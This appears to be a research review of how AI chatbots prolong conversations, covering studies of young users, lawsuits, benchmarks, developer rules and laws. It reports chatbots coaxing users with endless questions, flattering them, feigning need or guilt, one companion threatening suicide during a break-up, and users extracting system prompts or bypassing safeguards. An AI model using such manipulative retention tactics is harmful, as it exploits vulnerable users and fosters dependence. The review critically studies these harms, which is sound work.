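Chat records have advantages over experiments, particularly for studying rare harms. If one user in a thousand were prone to a delusional spiral, Kirk and colleagues' main trial, with 2,028 people, would probably include about two of them, and even severe harm to both would barely change the trial's averages. Researchers who look for people who have already been harmed can collect 19 cases and read what each person and the chatbot wrote.

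Records also cover much longer periods than experiments do. De Freitas and colleagues watched people for up to ten minutes after a goodbye, and the longest trials of attachment lasted about a month, while one of the logs of delusional conversations spans 1,006 days. Nobody paid these people to keep talking or chose their subjects, so the records capture what they did by choice, including at hours and lengths that no ethics board would approve. Researchers would have to step in if a trial participant began to believe that the chatbot was sentient and enslaved, but the logs show how such conversations continued without intervention.

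## Interviews, diaries and case reports from young and vulnerable users

Researchers usually have to ask users, or read what they have written about themselves, to learn why they kept chatting and what else they would have done with the evening, because chat records seldom show either. Chen and Hiniker, of the University of Washington, interviewed 16 people from seven countries about romances with AI companions that had begun when they were 18 to 25. Some had used companion apps, while others had romances with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Thirteen participants also shared excerpts from their chats, which they picked in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation.

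### Endless coaxing

Chen and Hiniker call it "endless coaxing" when a companion ends each turn with a follow-up question, which keeps the user talking. Their clearest example comes from a 19-year-old man with a companion on Grok, xAI's chatbot. When he told it he felt a bit down, it encouraged him to describe his feelings. He did, and he said its words had made him feel better.

The conversation had reached a point where it could end, but the companion replied, "Tell me more about how you're feeling now?" It asked the user whether he felt warmth or just relief, offered to sweet-talk him if he preferred to stay quiet, and added, "I've got all the time for you."

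The first invitation in that exchange seems to have helped him, and the second came after he had already been helped. A rule against all questions would have removed both. Chen and Hiniker don't report how long he stayed afterwards, so the example illustrates the habit but doesn't show its effect on session length.

Chatbots can also coax users into a later conversation. When a ChatGPT user left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear that night how everything had gone. He was free to leave, but he now had something like an appointment to return. A woman who used Replika recalled, "Every time I said something, she had something else to ask me." When she decided to delete the app after an exam, the farewell conversation made her second-guess the decision.

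Some companion chatbots kept people talking by claiming to need them. One man told his companion he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It said his remark had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what worried it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's supposed fears. Another companion repeatedly asked a woman every morning whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did.

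Guilt explained none of the extra engagement in De Freitas's experiments on goodbyes, but those participants had used the chatbot for 15 minutes at most. People in Chen and Hiniker's study had used their chatbots for months and described feeling obliged to look after them. That fits De Freitas's suggestion that guilt works better in a long relationship, though 16 interviews can't confirm it.

The most extreme appeal came from the companion based on a mentally ill character, which threatened to kill itself when the woman tried to break up with it. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship.

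Another woman's companion chatbot would express anger during arguments and block her. Winning it back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. The arguments therefore made the company money, whether or not anyone there had planned them.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design AI companions to hold on to their users. Their interviews are good evidence that users experience companions this way, but weaker evidence that companies intend it. The researchers saw only the excerpts that people chose to share, and a character can act jealous or needy because the user described it that way. Their advice to developers applies whether or not the effect is intended. They want companions to accept a break-up gracefully, and they point out that people in loving relationships don't end every turn with a question.

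### What teenagers gave up

Teenagers are harder to interview about chatbot dependence, partly because many hide their chatbot use from their families. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) instead read teenagers' posts on Reddit's Character.AI forum for *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*. They searched for words such as "obsess", "unhealthy" and "addict", used a language model to find posts whose writers said they were 13 to 17, and checked the results by hand. This left 318 posts from January 2023 to April 2025, when the app still accepted users as young as 13.

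In 40 of the posts, teenagers described putting Character.AI ahead of everything else, including schoolwork, friends and looking after themselves. One used it through every break and lunch at school and had skipped classes for it. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, or almost 13 hours a day. Others had lost sleep, skipped meals, or given up drawing and writing fan fiction. One had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased the posts so that nobody could trace them, so their quotations are not the teenagers' exact words.

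Many of these teenagers wanted to stop. Frustration at their own use was the most common theme, appearing in 60 posts, and 15 posts described quitting and then returning. Some reinstalled the app whenever they felt low. One had deleted it but felt guilty about abandoning the characters. Another found it hard to stop because there was always another story to try.

None of the study's themes concerns questions or invitations at the end of a chatbot's replies. The teenagers blamed comfort, attachment and endless possibilities. Closing invitations may have had little to do with their difficulties, or the teenagers may have stopped noticing them. Forum posts can't show which explanation is right, because people can report only the influences they are aware of.

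In 18 posts, teenagers used the app less once they had made friends, started a relationship or found other things to do, which suggests that it had often been a substitute for these. In another 17, they had lost interest because stricter filters made the characters dull. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that chatbots offer natural stopping points and let users save a story before leaving, as many video games do.

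*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a later study by three members of the same research group, took a wider sample. It started with 260 Reddit communities and ended with 3,930 posts that a language model classified as likely to be by teenagers. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model attributed to teenagers had the same label in the reference set, but the model missed about a quarter of the posts that the reference set attributed to teenagers. The study did not verify the writers' ages.

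In these posts, guilt was one reason users found it hard to leave. One user's character acted upset whenever the user mentioned going away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed like hurting the chatbot, despite knowing that it wasn't real. If knowing this doesn't remove the guilt, a "you are talking to an AI" notice may not help such a user much.

Other posts described something closer to emotional dependence. One user had a panic attack on waking up to find the site down. Another kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. The harm did not always affect grades. One teenager did well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it and still thought about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

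Namvarpour and colleagues placed 1,730 posts in a group about the costs of dependence, such as guilt, trouble at school and loss of control, and 1,553 in a group about AI as an always-available source of support. A post could belong to both groups. These counts don't show how common either experience is, because the researchers searched for posts about dependence and instructed the model that extracted quotations to prioritize dependence and distress.

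### Roleplay, companionship and rabbit holes

Some people feel addicted to a chatbot without being attached to it. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people of any age described their own addictive use. The researchers sorted these accounts into three types of addiction and assigned a primary type to anyone who fitted more than one.

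| Type | What the person does | What draws them | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | Becomes absorbed in fictional worlds and characters | Escape from daily life, contact with admired characters | 125 |
| Pseudosocial Companion | Becomes attached to a chatbot as if it were a real person | Intimacy, or support like a therapist's | 86 |
| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | Compulsively asks for more information | Instant answers to any question | 13 |

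The researchers could not classify the remaining entries by type. Companionship defines only the Pseudosocial Companion type. People in that group often mentioned loneliness and a chatbot that always agreed with them. Roleplay was more common, so rules that cover only chatbots posing as friends or partners could miss the largest group.

Shen and colleagues trace all three types to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. On this account, users keep chatting in large part because they think of new things to ask for. One person couldn't stop thinking about how to continue the countless stories they had begun, and a chatbot that never asked a question would still have continued them on request. Chatbots that end their replies by suggesting a plot twist or another fact to look up could strengthen the urge to continue, but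 the study doesn't measure whether they do.

People who tried to delete their Character.AI accounts saw a message warning that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". A language model might produce a clingy goodbye without anyone intending it, but this was a fixed message in the app's account settings, so it plainly came from the company. One user called it "weirdly manipulative" and suspected that it would make children change their minds.

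Different methods also helped different users break the habit. Simply trying to stop, often by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Seeking out real relationships helped all four of the Pseudosocial Companion users who rated it, but none of the three roleplayers. Roleplayers did better with substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or gaming. These numbers are too small to base advice on, but the methods could be tested in a trial.

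Shen and colleagues and the Character.AI study both use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's checklist of six signs of addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, it changes their mood, they need more and more of it to feel satisfied, they feel distress when they stop, it conflicts with the rest of their life, and they return to it after quitting. Critics argue that the label "addiction" isn't justified because there is too little evidence that chatbot use impairs people's lives. The Reddit posts do describe impairment, such as skipped classes and lost friendships, but no clinician examined the people who wrote them.

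### Overthinking with a general assistant

Most of the adults in Vecchione and colleagues' study, released in May 2026, began using general assistants for work, study or planning and drifted into talking about their feelings, without having looked for a companion. The researchers interviewed all 18 participants, and eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. The diaries recorded sessions of fifteen minutes to four hours.

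The woman who confided in a chatbot to spare her friends found it both a help and a nuisance. She wished she had a person to talk to instead. She felt that the chatbot enabled her habit of "dissecting every little situation" when she "probably could have just moved on a lot faster", a pattern that resembles co-rumination. She thought that a conversation "shouldn't just be endless" if someone wants to move forward.

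Her account doesn't separate the chatbot's questions from its agreement. Vecchione and colleagues argue that the two work together, because users have little reason to reconsider when a chatbot takes their side and then invites them to say more. Several participants called their chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. Maintaining such instructions takes effort, and people have the least energy for it when they are upset.

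Participants noticed the chatbot's invitations to continue at the end of its replies more than the teenagers on Reddit seem to have. One observed that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. Another had told the chatbot to shut up and stop trying to make her continue. A third told it to end the conversation and ask nothing more. It replied with something like "Okay, I won't bother you", which annoyed her because it still had the last word.

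Vecchione and colleagues describe this as resistance to ending the session. That seems fair when a chatbot keeps asking questions, but less so for the last reply. Chatbots normally answer every message, so users who wait for one to go unanswered will keep waiting. A short acknowledgement with no question is about the best a chatbot can do unless its developer lets it send nothing.

Leaving could also feel bad for reasons unrelated to the last message. A man who had regularly talked for hours at a time noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back, and called his use an addiction. Another participant had begun to turn away from character chatbots after learning about their manipulative goodbyes. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with De Freitas's later finding that curiosity has less effect on people who recognise an attempt to manipulate them.

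### How many young people use AI companions

These studies describe a few hundred or a few thousand accounts in detail, while surveys suggest how many young people might have similar experiences. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reported on a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which Gallup conducted with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Of these respondents, 33% had an AI companion and 68% had asked AI for advice.

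About 93% of the young people in Gallup's survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one had an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the young people with AI companions. Most of those with AI companions therefore also had a strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but a survey can't show whether the loneliness came first.

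*Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar figure from a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion, and most of those said it was easier to open up to it than to certain friends or family members. This suggests how much they might disclose if a chatbot kept asking, but it does not measure dependence, because someone can find it easier to tell a chatbot about an embarrassing rash and still rely on their friends for everything else.

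Combining the surveys with the Reddit studies would not give a reliable estimate of how many young people rely too much on chatbots. The Character.AI forum has more than 2.5 million members, and the teenagers' 318 posts came from 291 accounts. Dividing the number of accounts by the number of members would not give a rate of overreliance, because most teenagers who use the app never post about it. Those who are content, or too absorbed to see a problem, have little reason to ask strangers how to quit.

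Samples like these also have no comparison group. If 24 posts report that a teenager lost friends while using Character.AI, we can't tell how many friendships similar teenagers lost without it. The interview studies have the same weakness. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had written publicly about their AI romances, and Vecchione and colleagues accepted only people who already used chatbots for support at least once a week. Such accounts can show that an experience happens and suggest why, but not how often it happens or whether the chatbot caused it.

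### Who may be more susceptible, and who benefits

Adolescents have particular reasons to form attachments to chatbots. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that teenagers still need guidance but increasingly want independence from the adults who usually provide it. They can get support from a chatbot without asking permission, waiting for an appointment or telling a parent. They are also working out who they are and what to expect from a partner, and often have few relationships to compare with an always attentive companion. A 14-year-old may find it harder than an adult to recognise that a chatbot's "please don't go" is generated text.

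This reasoning is plausible, but no study described here gave teenagers and adults the same closing invitation and compared their responses. De Freitas tested farewell hooks only on adults, and researchers would need strong safeguards to repeat those experiments with children.

Isolated people, such as those who live and work alone, have fewer interruptions to end their conversations with a chatbot. For other users, a friend at the door or a partner who wants to go to bed will end many conversations, even when the chatbot has just asked an inviting question. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants, a remote worker with few outside contacts, relied on Claude as a "pseudo friend". A chatbot may also make other people seem less necessary. When a Replika user in Chen and Hiniker's study worried about dying alone, her companion told her that she would meet many people, then added, "and you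 have me."

People in crisis may find it hardest to judge whether another hour of talking is helping. Vecchione and colleagues excluded anyone in acute distress, which was the ethical choice but means their study can't describe the users at greatest risk. Not all results so far suggest that vulnerable users are affected more. In the small Princeton trial of Replika, vulnerable participants reported no greater impact than the others.

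The qualities that make these users more susceptible can also make a chatbot more valuable to them. One teenager on Reddit found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and came to understand their gender better. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings. A third found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it directly. What the first two learned with the chatbot could help them with other people.

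Some users benefited much more. A teenager who had left school at 15 and seen many therapists saw no reason to keep going before finding Character.AI. An autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study felt that his companion understood his family troubles and helped his mental health, and he thought it was worth the $40 he paid. A participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study couldn't afford therapy at $200 or even at a reduced rate.

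These accounts also come from self-selected people, so neither they nor the complaints can show whether chatbots help or harm most users. The favorable accounts do explain why a sudden ban can hurt. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, and many teenagers reported distress when they lost their companions. Namvarpour and colleagues argue for helping young people leave on their own terms. Companies can remove the features that coax teenagers to stay without cutting off their access to the chatbot.

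### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known individual cases became public through lawsuits. A complaint gives one side's account and is written to win the case, so its claims about what a company intended are allegations until a court tests them.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of intense conversations with the app's characters. The complaint alleges that the company deliberately made its product addictive to children and presented its characters as real people, and that Setzer lost interest in life outside the app. It quotes a final conversation in which a character he loved urged him to come home to it.

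Character.AI expressed sorrow over his death but denied the allegations. It pointed to new safety measures, including a notice after an hour of use, and argued in court that the constitutional right to free speech protects what its chatbots write. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss most of the case on that ground. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether the app's design contributed to his death.

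Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it about suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through its memory, humanlike empathy and constant validation, and that the chatbot drew Adam away from his family. The complaint is therefore about how the chatbot converses as a whole, and closing invitations to keep talking are at most one part of that.

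OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its court response that November, it argued that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. On the charge of prolonging conversations, the company said after the suit was filed that it does not aim to hold people's attention and does not measure success by time spent.

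The Raines' amended complaint alleges that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in 2024 instructed them not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised it. The Raines say this put engagement before safety. The same instruction told the model to encourage users to seek support. Crisis counsellors also do this while keeping a suicidal caller talking.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, a chatbot might suggest a crisis line early on but give a harmful answer many messages later. If a chatbot ends a reply by inviting a user in crisis to keep talking, and the conversation lasts another hour as a result, the invitation could therefore be dangerous even if it sounds kind.

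## Model tests, developers' instructions and laws against prolonging

An invitation to keep talking can be kind or dangerous, depending on who gets it and when, so it is hard to write a rule against such invitations. Still, researchers have built tests that score chatbots on them, AI companies have told their models to avoid them, and several legislatures have passed laws on companion apps. Most of these efforts target guilt, cliffhangers and false intimacy, and few address ordinary questions at the end of a reply.

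### How EUDAIMONIA looks for hooks

Huang and colleagues built the EUDAIMONIA test from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. They used a series of increasingly capable models to search it for opening messages in casual chats that had drawn an undesirable reply. They kept 322 of these messages and had models rewrite 647 others to make an undesirable reply more likely while still sounding like something a person would type.

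Each message has its own list of mistakes to check for, from a set of nine that includes engagement hooks, flattery and claims to have feelings. There are 3,147 checks in all, and about 510 of them concern hooks. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a chatbot's reply and makes a yes-or-no decision on each check:

violation rate = failed checks / all checks

When checking for hooks, the judge gets the general definition, the eight patterns and the exception for users who asked for a chatty friend or companion. A response fails if it matches any one of the patterns.

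The table shows the overall rates for some recent models. The second column comes from 229 longer conversations, in which a model fails a check if any one of its replies fails it.

| Model | Opening reply | Conversations of two to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
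| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 55.6% | 67.0% |

These rates cover all nine mistakes. On hooks alone, Grok 4.7 again did best, and the failure rates of the best and worst of the 26 models differed by more than 50 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 36% of the hook checks, or 34% when it could reason at length before answering. These figures don't show how often chatbots use hooks in everyday conversation, because the researchers selected messages that had already led at least one model to make a mistake.

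Grok's good score is also weak evidence about companions. EUDAIMONIA sends each message without a system prompt and doesn't penalize hooks when the user has asked for a companion, so it doesn't test products like the Grok companion that had "all the time" for the 19-year-old in Chen and Hiniker's study.

Another gap in the main test is that people are seldom ready to leave after their first message. Hooks made up 16% of the checks on opening replies but 26% of those in longer conversations, which suggests they become more prominent as a chat goes on. Even these conversations stop at five turns, long before the hour or more that worries critics.

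### Two other tests

DarkBench, which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues released in 2025, tests for six kinds of manipulation with 660 prompts that the researchers wrote or generated. One of the six, misleadingly named "user retention", is fostering a false sense of friendship, and it doesn't measure how many users return. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, showed this behavior in 97% of its replies to the relevant prompts. A chatbot could end every answer with a polite question about the user's day and still pass, provided it didn't pretend to be a friend.

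INTIMA, which researchers at the AI company Hugging Face published in the same year, has 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots. It classifies replies as reinforcing companionship (for example, by trying to keep the user engaged), maintaining a boundary, or doing neither. All four models in the original study reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

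INTIMA therefore starts from people who already treat a chatbot as a companion, while EUDAIMONIA starts mostly from small talk and requests for personal advice. A low score on one doesn't imply a low score on the other. None of the three tests measures whether a reply makes anyone continue the conversation for longer.

### Can a rubric tell a useful offer from a hook?

People using a rubric can agree on what counts as an engagement hook. Huang and colleagues had pairs of annotators judge 20 replies for hooks, and the pairs agreed on 19. AI judges were less reliable, with Claude Opus 4.6 agreeing with the annotators 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 57.5%. Across the whole test, Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49% of the replies it checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79% of the same replies.

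When the researchers reworded messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks also changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more often than for any other mistake. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Still, a difference of a few points between two models' hook rates means little. The overall ranking is more reliable, because it barely changed when other companies' models did the judging.

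The rubric's wording raises a different problem. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might write, "I feel better now. I'll call her tomorrow." The table applies the eight patterns literally to five invented replies to that message.

| Reply | Closest pattern | Does it press her to answer now? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm glad. I hope the call goes well." | None | No |
| "I'm glad. I'm always here for you." | Always-available framing | No |
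| "I'm glad. Let me know how it goes!" | Call to action | No, but it invites her back |
| "What do you think hurt you most about what she said?" | None | Yes |
| "There's one mistake people make in these calls. Want to know it?" | Cliffhanger | Yes |

Two of the three replies that match a pattern let her put the phone down. The question that keeps her in the conversation matches none of the eight patterns. A judge might still flag that question under the general definition, but a developer who trained a chatbot to avoid the eight patterns could produce one that is less warm and asks just as many questions.

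A better rubric would be based on whether the user had already got what they came for, and whether the chatbot could have included what it is offering in its answer. To apply it, a judge would need to see the whole conversation and infer its purpose, and would still make mistakes. If a chatbot corrects a cover letter and then offers to check the CV, the same offer may save one applicant some typing and waste another's time.

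Developers may eventually be able to examine a model's internal activations as well as its replies. In *Asking Forever*, Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026) found activation patterns that make a model keep asking clarifying questions instead of finishing a task, whatever the subject.

### ChatGPT's closing offers

OpenAI seems to have tried to stop ChatGPT from ending replies with offers well before it announced any change. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, users posted what they said was its system prompt. The text forbade "opt-in questions" at the end of a reply and listed banned phrases such as "would you like me to" and "if you want, I can". It allowed at most one clarifying question, at the start of the reply and only if necessary, and told the model to take the next step if it was obvious.

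OpenAI has not confirmed that the text is genuine. Users obtain such prompts by getting the model to repeat its instructions, and the output can be garbled or made up. If the text is genuine, the instruction didn't work very well, because the offers continued in later models.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a new model on 3 March, compares the old and new models' replies to four requests. Six of the eight sample replies end by inviting the user to continue. The other two, both poems about a retiring mailman, do not.

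Some of these endings are more useful than others. The new model's questions about the arrow are useful because calculating its path requires a distance and the type of bow. When asked about baseball's biggest signing, the new model gives a long answer and then offers to explain "why this offseason felt quieter than expected despite huge implications". This is a teaser, since the model could have included the explanation in its answer or left it out. The older model's reply ends with a similar teaser. OpenAI described the new replies as smoother and more to the point, but did not comment on their endings.

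According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 16 March improved the model's "follow-up tone" and reduced teaser-style phrasing. The examples include "If you want…" as well as more obvious clickbait. In TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*, the writer, who had previously published instructions users could give ChatGPT to stop these endings, says they could "already see the difference" a day after the update.

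One journalist's impression is weak evidence, and OpenAI didn't say how many replies ended in a teaser before or after the update. An update to tone may also leave the number of invitations to continue unchanged. For example, a chatbot could replace "I can tell you three things that…" with "Shall I go into more detail?", which is less irritating but may be just as hard to ignore.

### What developers tell their models about dependence and leaving

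OpenAI's broader rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. It placed the section at the "root" level, so neither users nor businesses building on its models can override it. On paper, a companion app company using an OpenAI model could not instruct it to make users feel that it was all they had.

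OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified what kinds of relationship a chatbot may have with them. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) then reorganised the whole document around five values, including human agency and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) explains that supporting agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style.

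That leaves more to the model's judgement. A chatbot that understood human agency well would let the woman leave to call her sister without needing a list of forbidden phrases. But it could also reason that asking what hurt her most would help her understand herself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples are too obvious to teach the model how to handle difficult cases. Closing invitations are usually difficult because each one is harmless by itself.

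Anthropic's instructions deal more directly with users ending a conversation. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. It also says that if someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The system prompts Anthropic published for its Claude apps in early 2026 go further, telling Claude never to ask people to keep talking to it and not to try to get another message from someone who is ready to stop.

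Instructions like these may partly explain any difference between a model's behavior in a test and in a product. Claude Opus 4.6 failed over a third of EUDAIMONIA's hook checks when tested without a system prompt. It might do better in Anthropic's app and worse in another company's. No published comparison shows how much the instruction helps.

Google's approach seems mixed. In April 2026 it described protections meant to stop Gemini from acting as a companion to minors, simulating intimacy or expressing needs. However, a text that users extracted from Gemini 3 in late 2025, which Google has not confirmed, includes an instruction to end with one useful next step whenever relevant, with "Would you like me to…" as suggested wording. GPT-5's supposed prompt required nearly the opposite. Both instructions may have come from people trying to make the chatbot helpful.

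### Laws that interrupt the conversation

Developers can change their own rules at any time, but laws are harder to change. Most laws on companion chatbots so far require notices at fixed intervals.

| Law | Required notice | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York General Business Law, article 47 | The companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours | All users | In force since November 2025 |
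| California SB 243 | Take a break, and the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours | Users the company knows are minors | In force since January 2026 |
| China's interim measures on human-like AI services | A reminder after two hours of continuous use | All users | In force since July 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | The chatbot is not human, at least every three hours, or every hour for minors | All users | Takes effect in January 2027 |

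New York's notice reminds users that they are talking to software, which most people who use a companion app already know, but it doesn't tell them to take a break. The law's definition of an AI companion is more relevant to prolonging conversation. It covers systems that remember a user, sustain a dialogue about personal matters, and ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response. A general assistant that did all three could count as a companion. The law uses such questions to define which products it covers, but doesn't prohibit them. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that fails to give the notices or has no procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

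California's SB 243 also requires a procedure for suicidal users and lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft went much further and required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A chatbot that ends every reply with a question encourages a higher response rate almost by definition. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill, so the final law sets how often a company must interrupt the conversation but doesn't stop the company from encouraging the user to continue.

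### Laws against the techniques themselves

Washington's HB 2225 comes closer to banning conversation-prolonging design, though the relevant part protects only minors. It forbids "manipulative engagement techniques" that create or prolong an emotional relationship with a companion chatbot, such as prompting minors to return for emotional support, praising them excessively to prolong use, or discouraging them from taking breaks. A companion also may not simulate loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use it less or delete the account. Several of De Freitas's farewell hooks fit this description almost exactly. Oregon passed a similar law, SB 1546, which also takes effect in January 2027.

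These laws may not cover the teaser that kept people longest in De Freitas's experiment, "I want to say one more thing", because it expresses no distress and doesn't obviously build an emotional bond. They also protect only minors, so a company has to know or estimate a user's age before it can apply them.

China's rules protect adults too. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final measures with other agencies in April 2026. The draft prohibited companies from making it a design goal to induce dependence or replace social contact. It also required services to provide an easy exit and to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by button or keyword. The final measures keep the reminder and the duty not to obstruct people who want to leave. Of these laws, this comes closest to giving users a right to end a conversation, but it wouldn't help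 those who never ask to leave, and most users stop without saying so.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5 covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A prosecutor might make that case against a companion chatbot that threatened suicide when a user tried to leave. It would be very hard to make against a chatbot that asked "Would you like me to go on?", even if a billion such questions together caused people to lose a lot of sleep.

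If a legislature banned the plain closing question, companies would have to decide which of their chatbots' questions were necessary, as EUDAIMONIA's judges do, and could be fined for guessing wrong. A cautious company might stop its chatbot from asking anything, including whether a user is safe. In the United States, companies would also challenge such a law under the First Amendment. Character.AI has already argued that its chatbots' words are protected speech. A ban on obstructing users who say goodbye would be easier to write, because those users have already made their wishes clear.

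### Do reminders, time limits and age bans work?

There is little direct evidence about break reminders on chatbots. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, the company asks users whether it is a good time for a break, in a box with one button to keep chatting and another to say that the chat was helpful. It hasn't published how many people stop.

Online gambling offers a rough comparison. In 2014 Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths studied a pop-up that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. After the site introduced the message, about nine times as many gamblers stopped at that point, but they were still a small minority. Reminders probably help a few people and barely inconvenience everyone else, so they are worth having, but they help too few people to be relied on.

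A reminder every three hours also misses all but the longest sessions, and in Milton and colleagues' survey, feeling dependent was more clearly associated with frequent use than with long sessions. The teenager who reported 89 hours of use in a week would get about four reminders a day, assuming no breaks long enough to reset the three-hour count. When a reminder appears, the chatbot's last question is still on the screen, unanswered.

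Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do some harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that many people confide in chatbots because chatbots are not human and won't judge them, so these users learn nothing new from the reminder. It may also make someone who is isolated and distressed feel more strongly that no person is available. This is an argument rather than a trial result, but it deserves testing because so many laws now require these reminders.

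Strict time limits on video games have a poor record. South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. for about ten years. Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) found that the ban gave them about a minute and a half of extra sleep, and the country later dropped it. China limited minors' playing time in 2019. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data included players of all ages, so they could have missed a fall among minors. Teenagers can get around limits by borrowing a parent's account or switching to another game, and switching to another chatbot is no harder.

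An age ban avoids some of these problems because it denies minors the product. It would have stopped the teenagers who spent their school breaks on Character.AI from using that app, if the company could identify them. But identifying them requires either trusting the age people give or collecting identity documents and face scans from everyone, including adults. Teenagers who are turned away may move to an app with weaker safeguards, or to a general assistant they also need for homework.

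California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a related reason when he vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. The bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom supported its aim but thought it was so broad that it might lead to a total ban on minors using conversational AI.

### Cutting people off or letting them finish

Reminders, time limits and bans depend on time or the user's age, whereas a closure point depends on what the user has said. When the woman writes that she feels better and will call her sister, the chatbot wishes her luck and asks nothing. She can leave after six minutes if she has reached that point, or if she needs an hour, she can keep talking without being cut off mid-sentence.

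Such a reply does her very little harm if the chatbot is wrong about her, because she can still type another message. A mistaken cut-off leaves her with nobody to talk to, possibly at two in the morning. Companies could therefore tolerate many more mistakes with closure points than with time limits.

De Freitas's experiments give some reason to think that people will leave when given the opportunity. Participants hardly stayed after the chatbot replied with a plain goodbye, although they had said goodbye because they were told to. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot that recognises closure points earlier in a conversation makes people less dependent or only shortens their conversations.

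Developers could also keep useful suggestions without putting them in the reply. WaLLM, the WhatsApp assistant, put its follow-up questions behind a button, and people rarely chose one. That may be about right for users, since those who wanted a suggestion could get one and the rest didn't have to turn it down. A company could also make closing invitations a setting that is off by default. Design codes can help too. In theirs, Huang and colleagues ask companies to support time limits that users set for themselves, although EUDAIMONIA doesn't test for this.

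Therapists would object that a chatbot that treats every "I'm fine now" as a cue to end the conversation could miss someone who isn't fine. Clients often mention the most important thing as they are about to leave, and a good therapist notices. The chatbot therefore needs an exception for signs of danger, and asking everyone one more question is a poor substitute for it.

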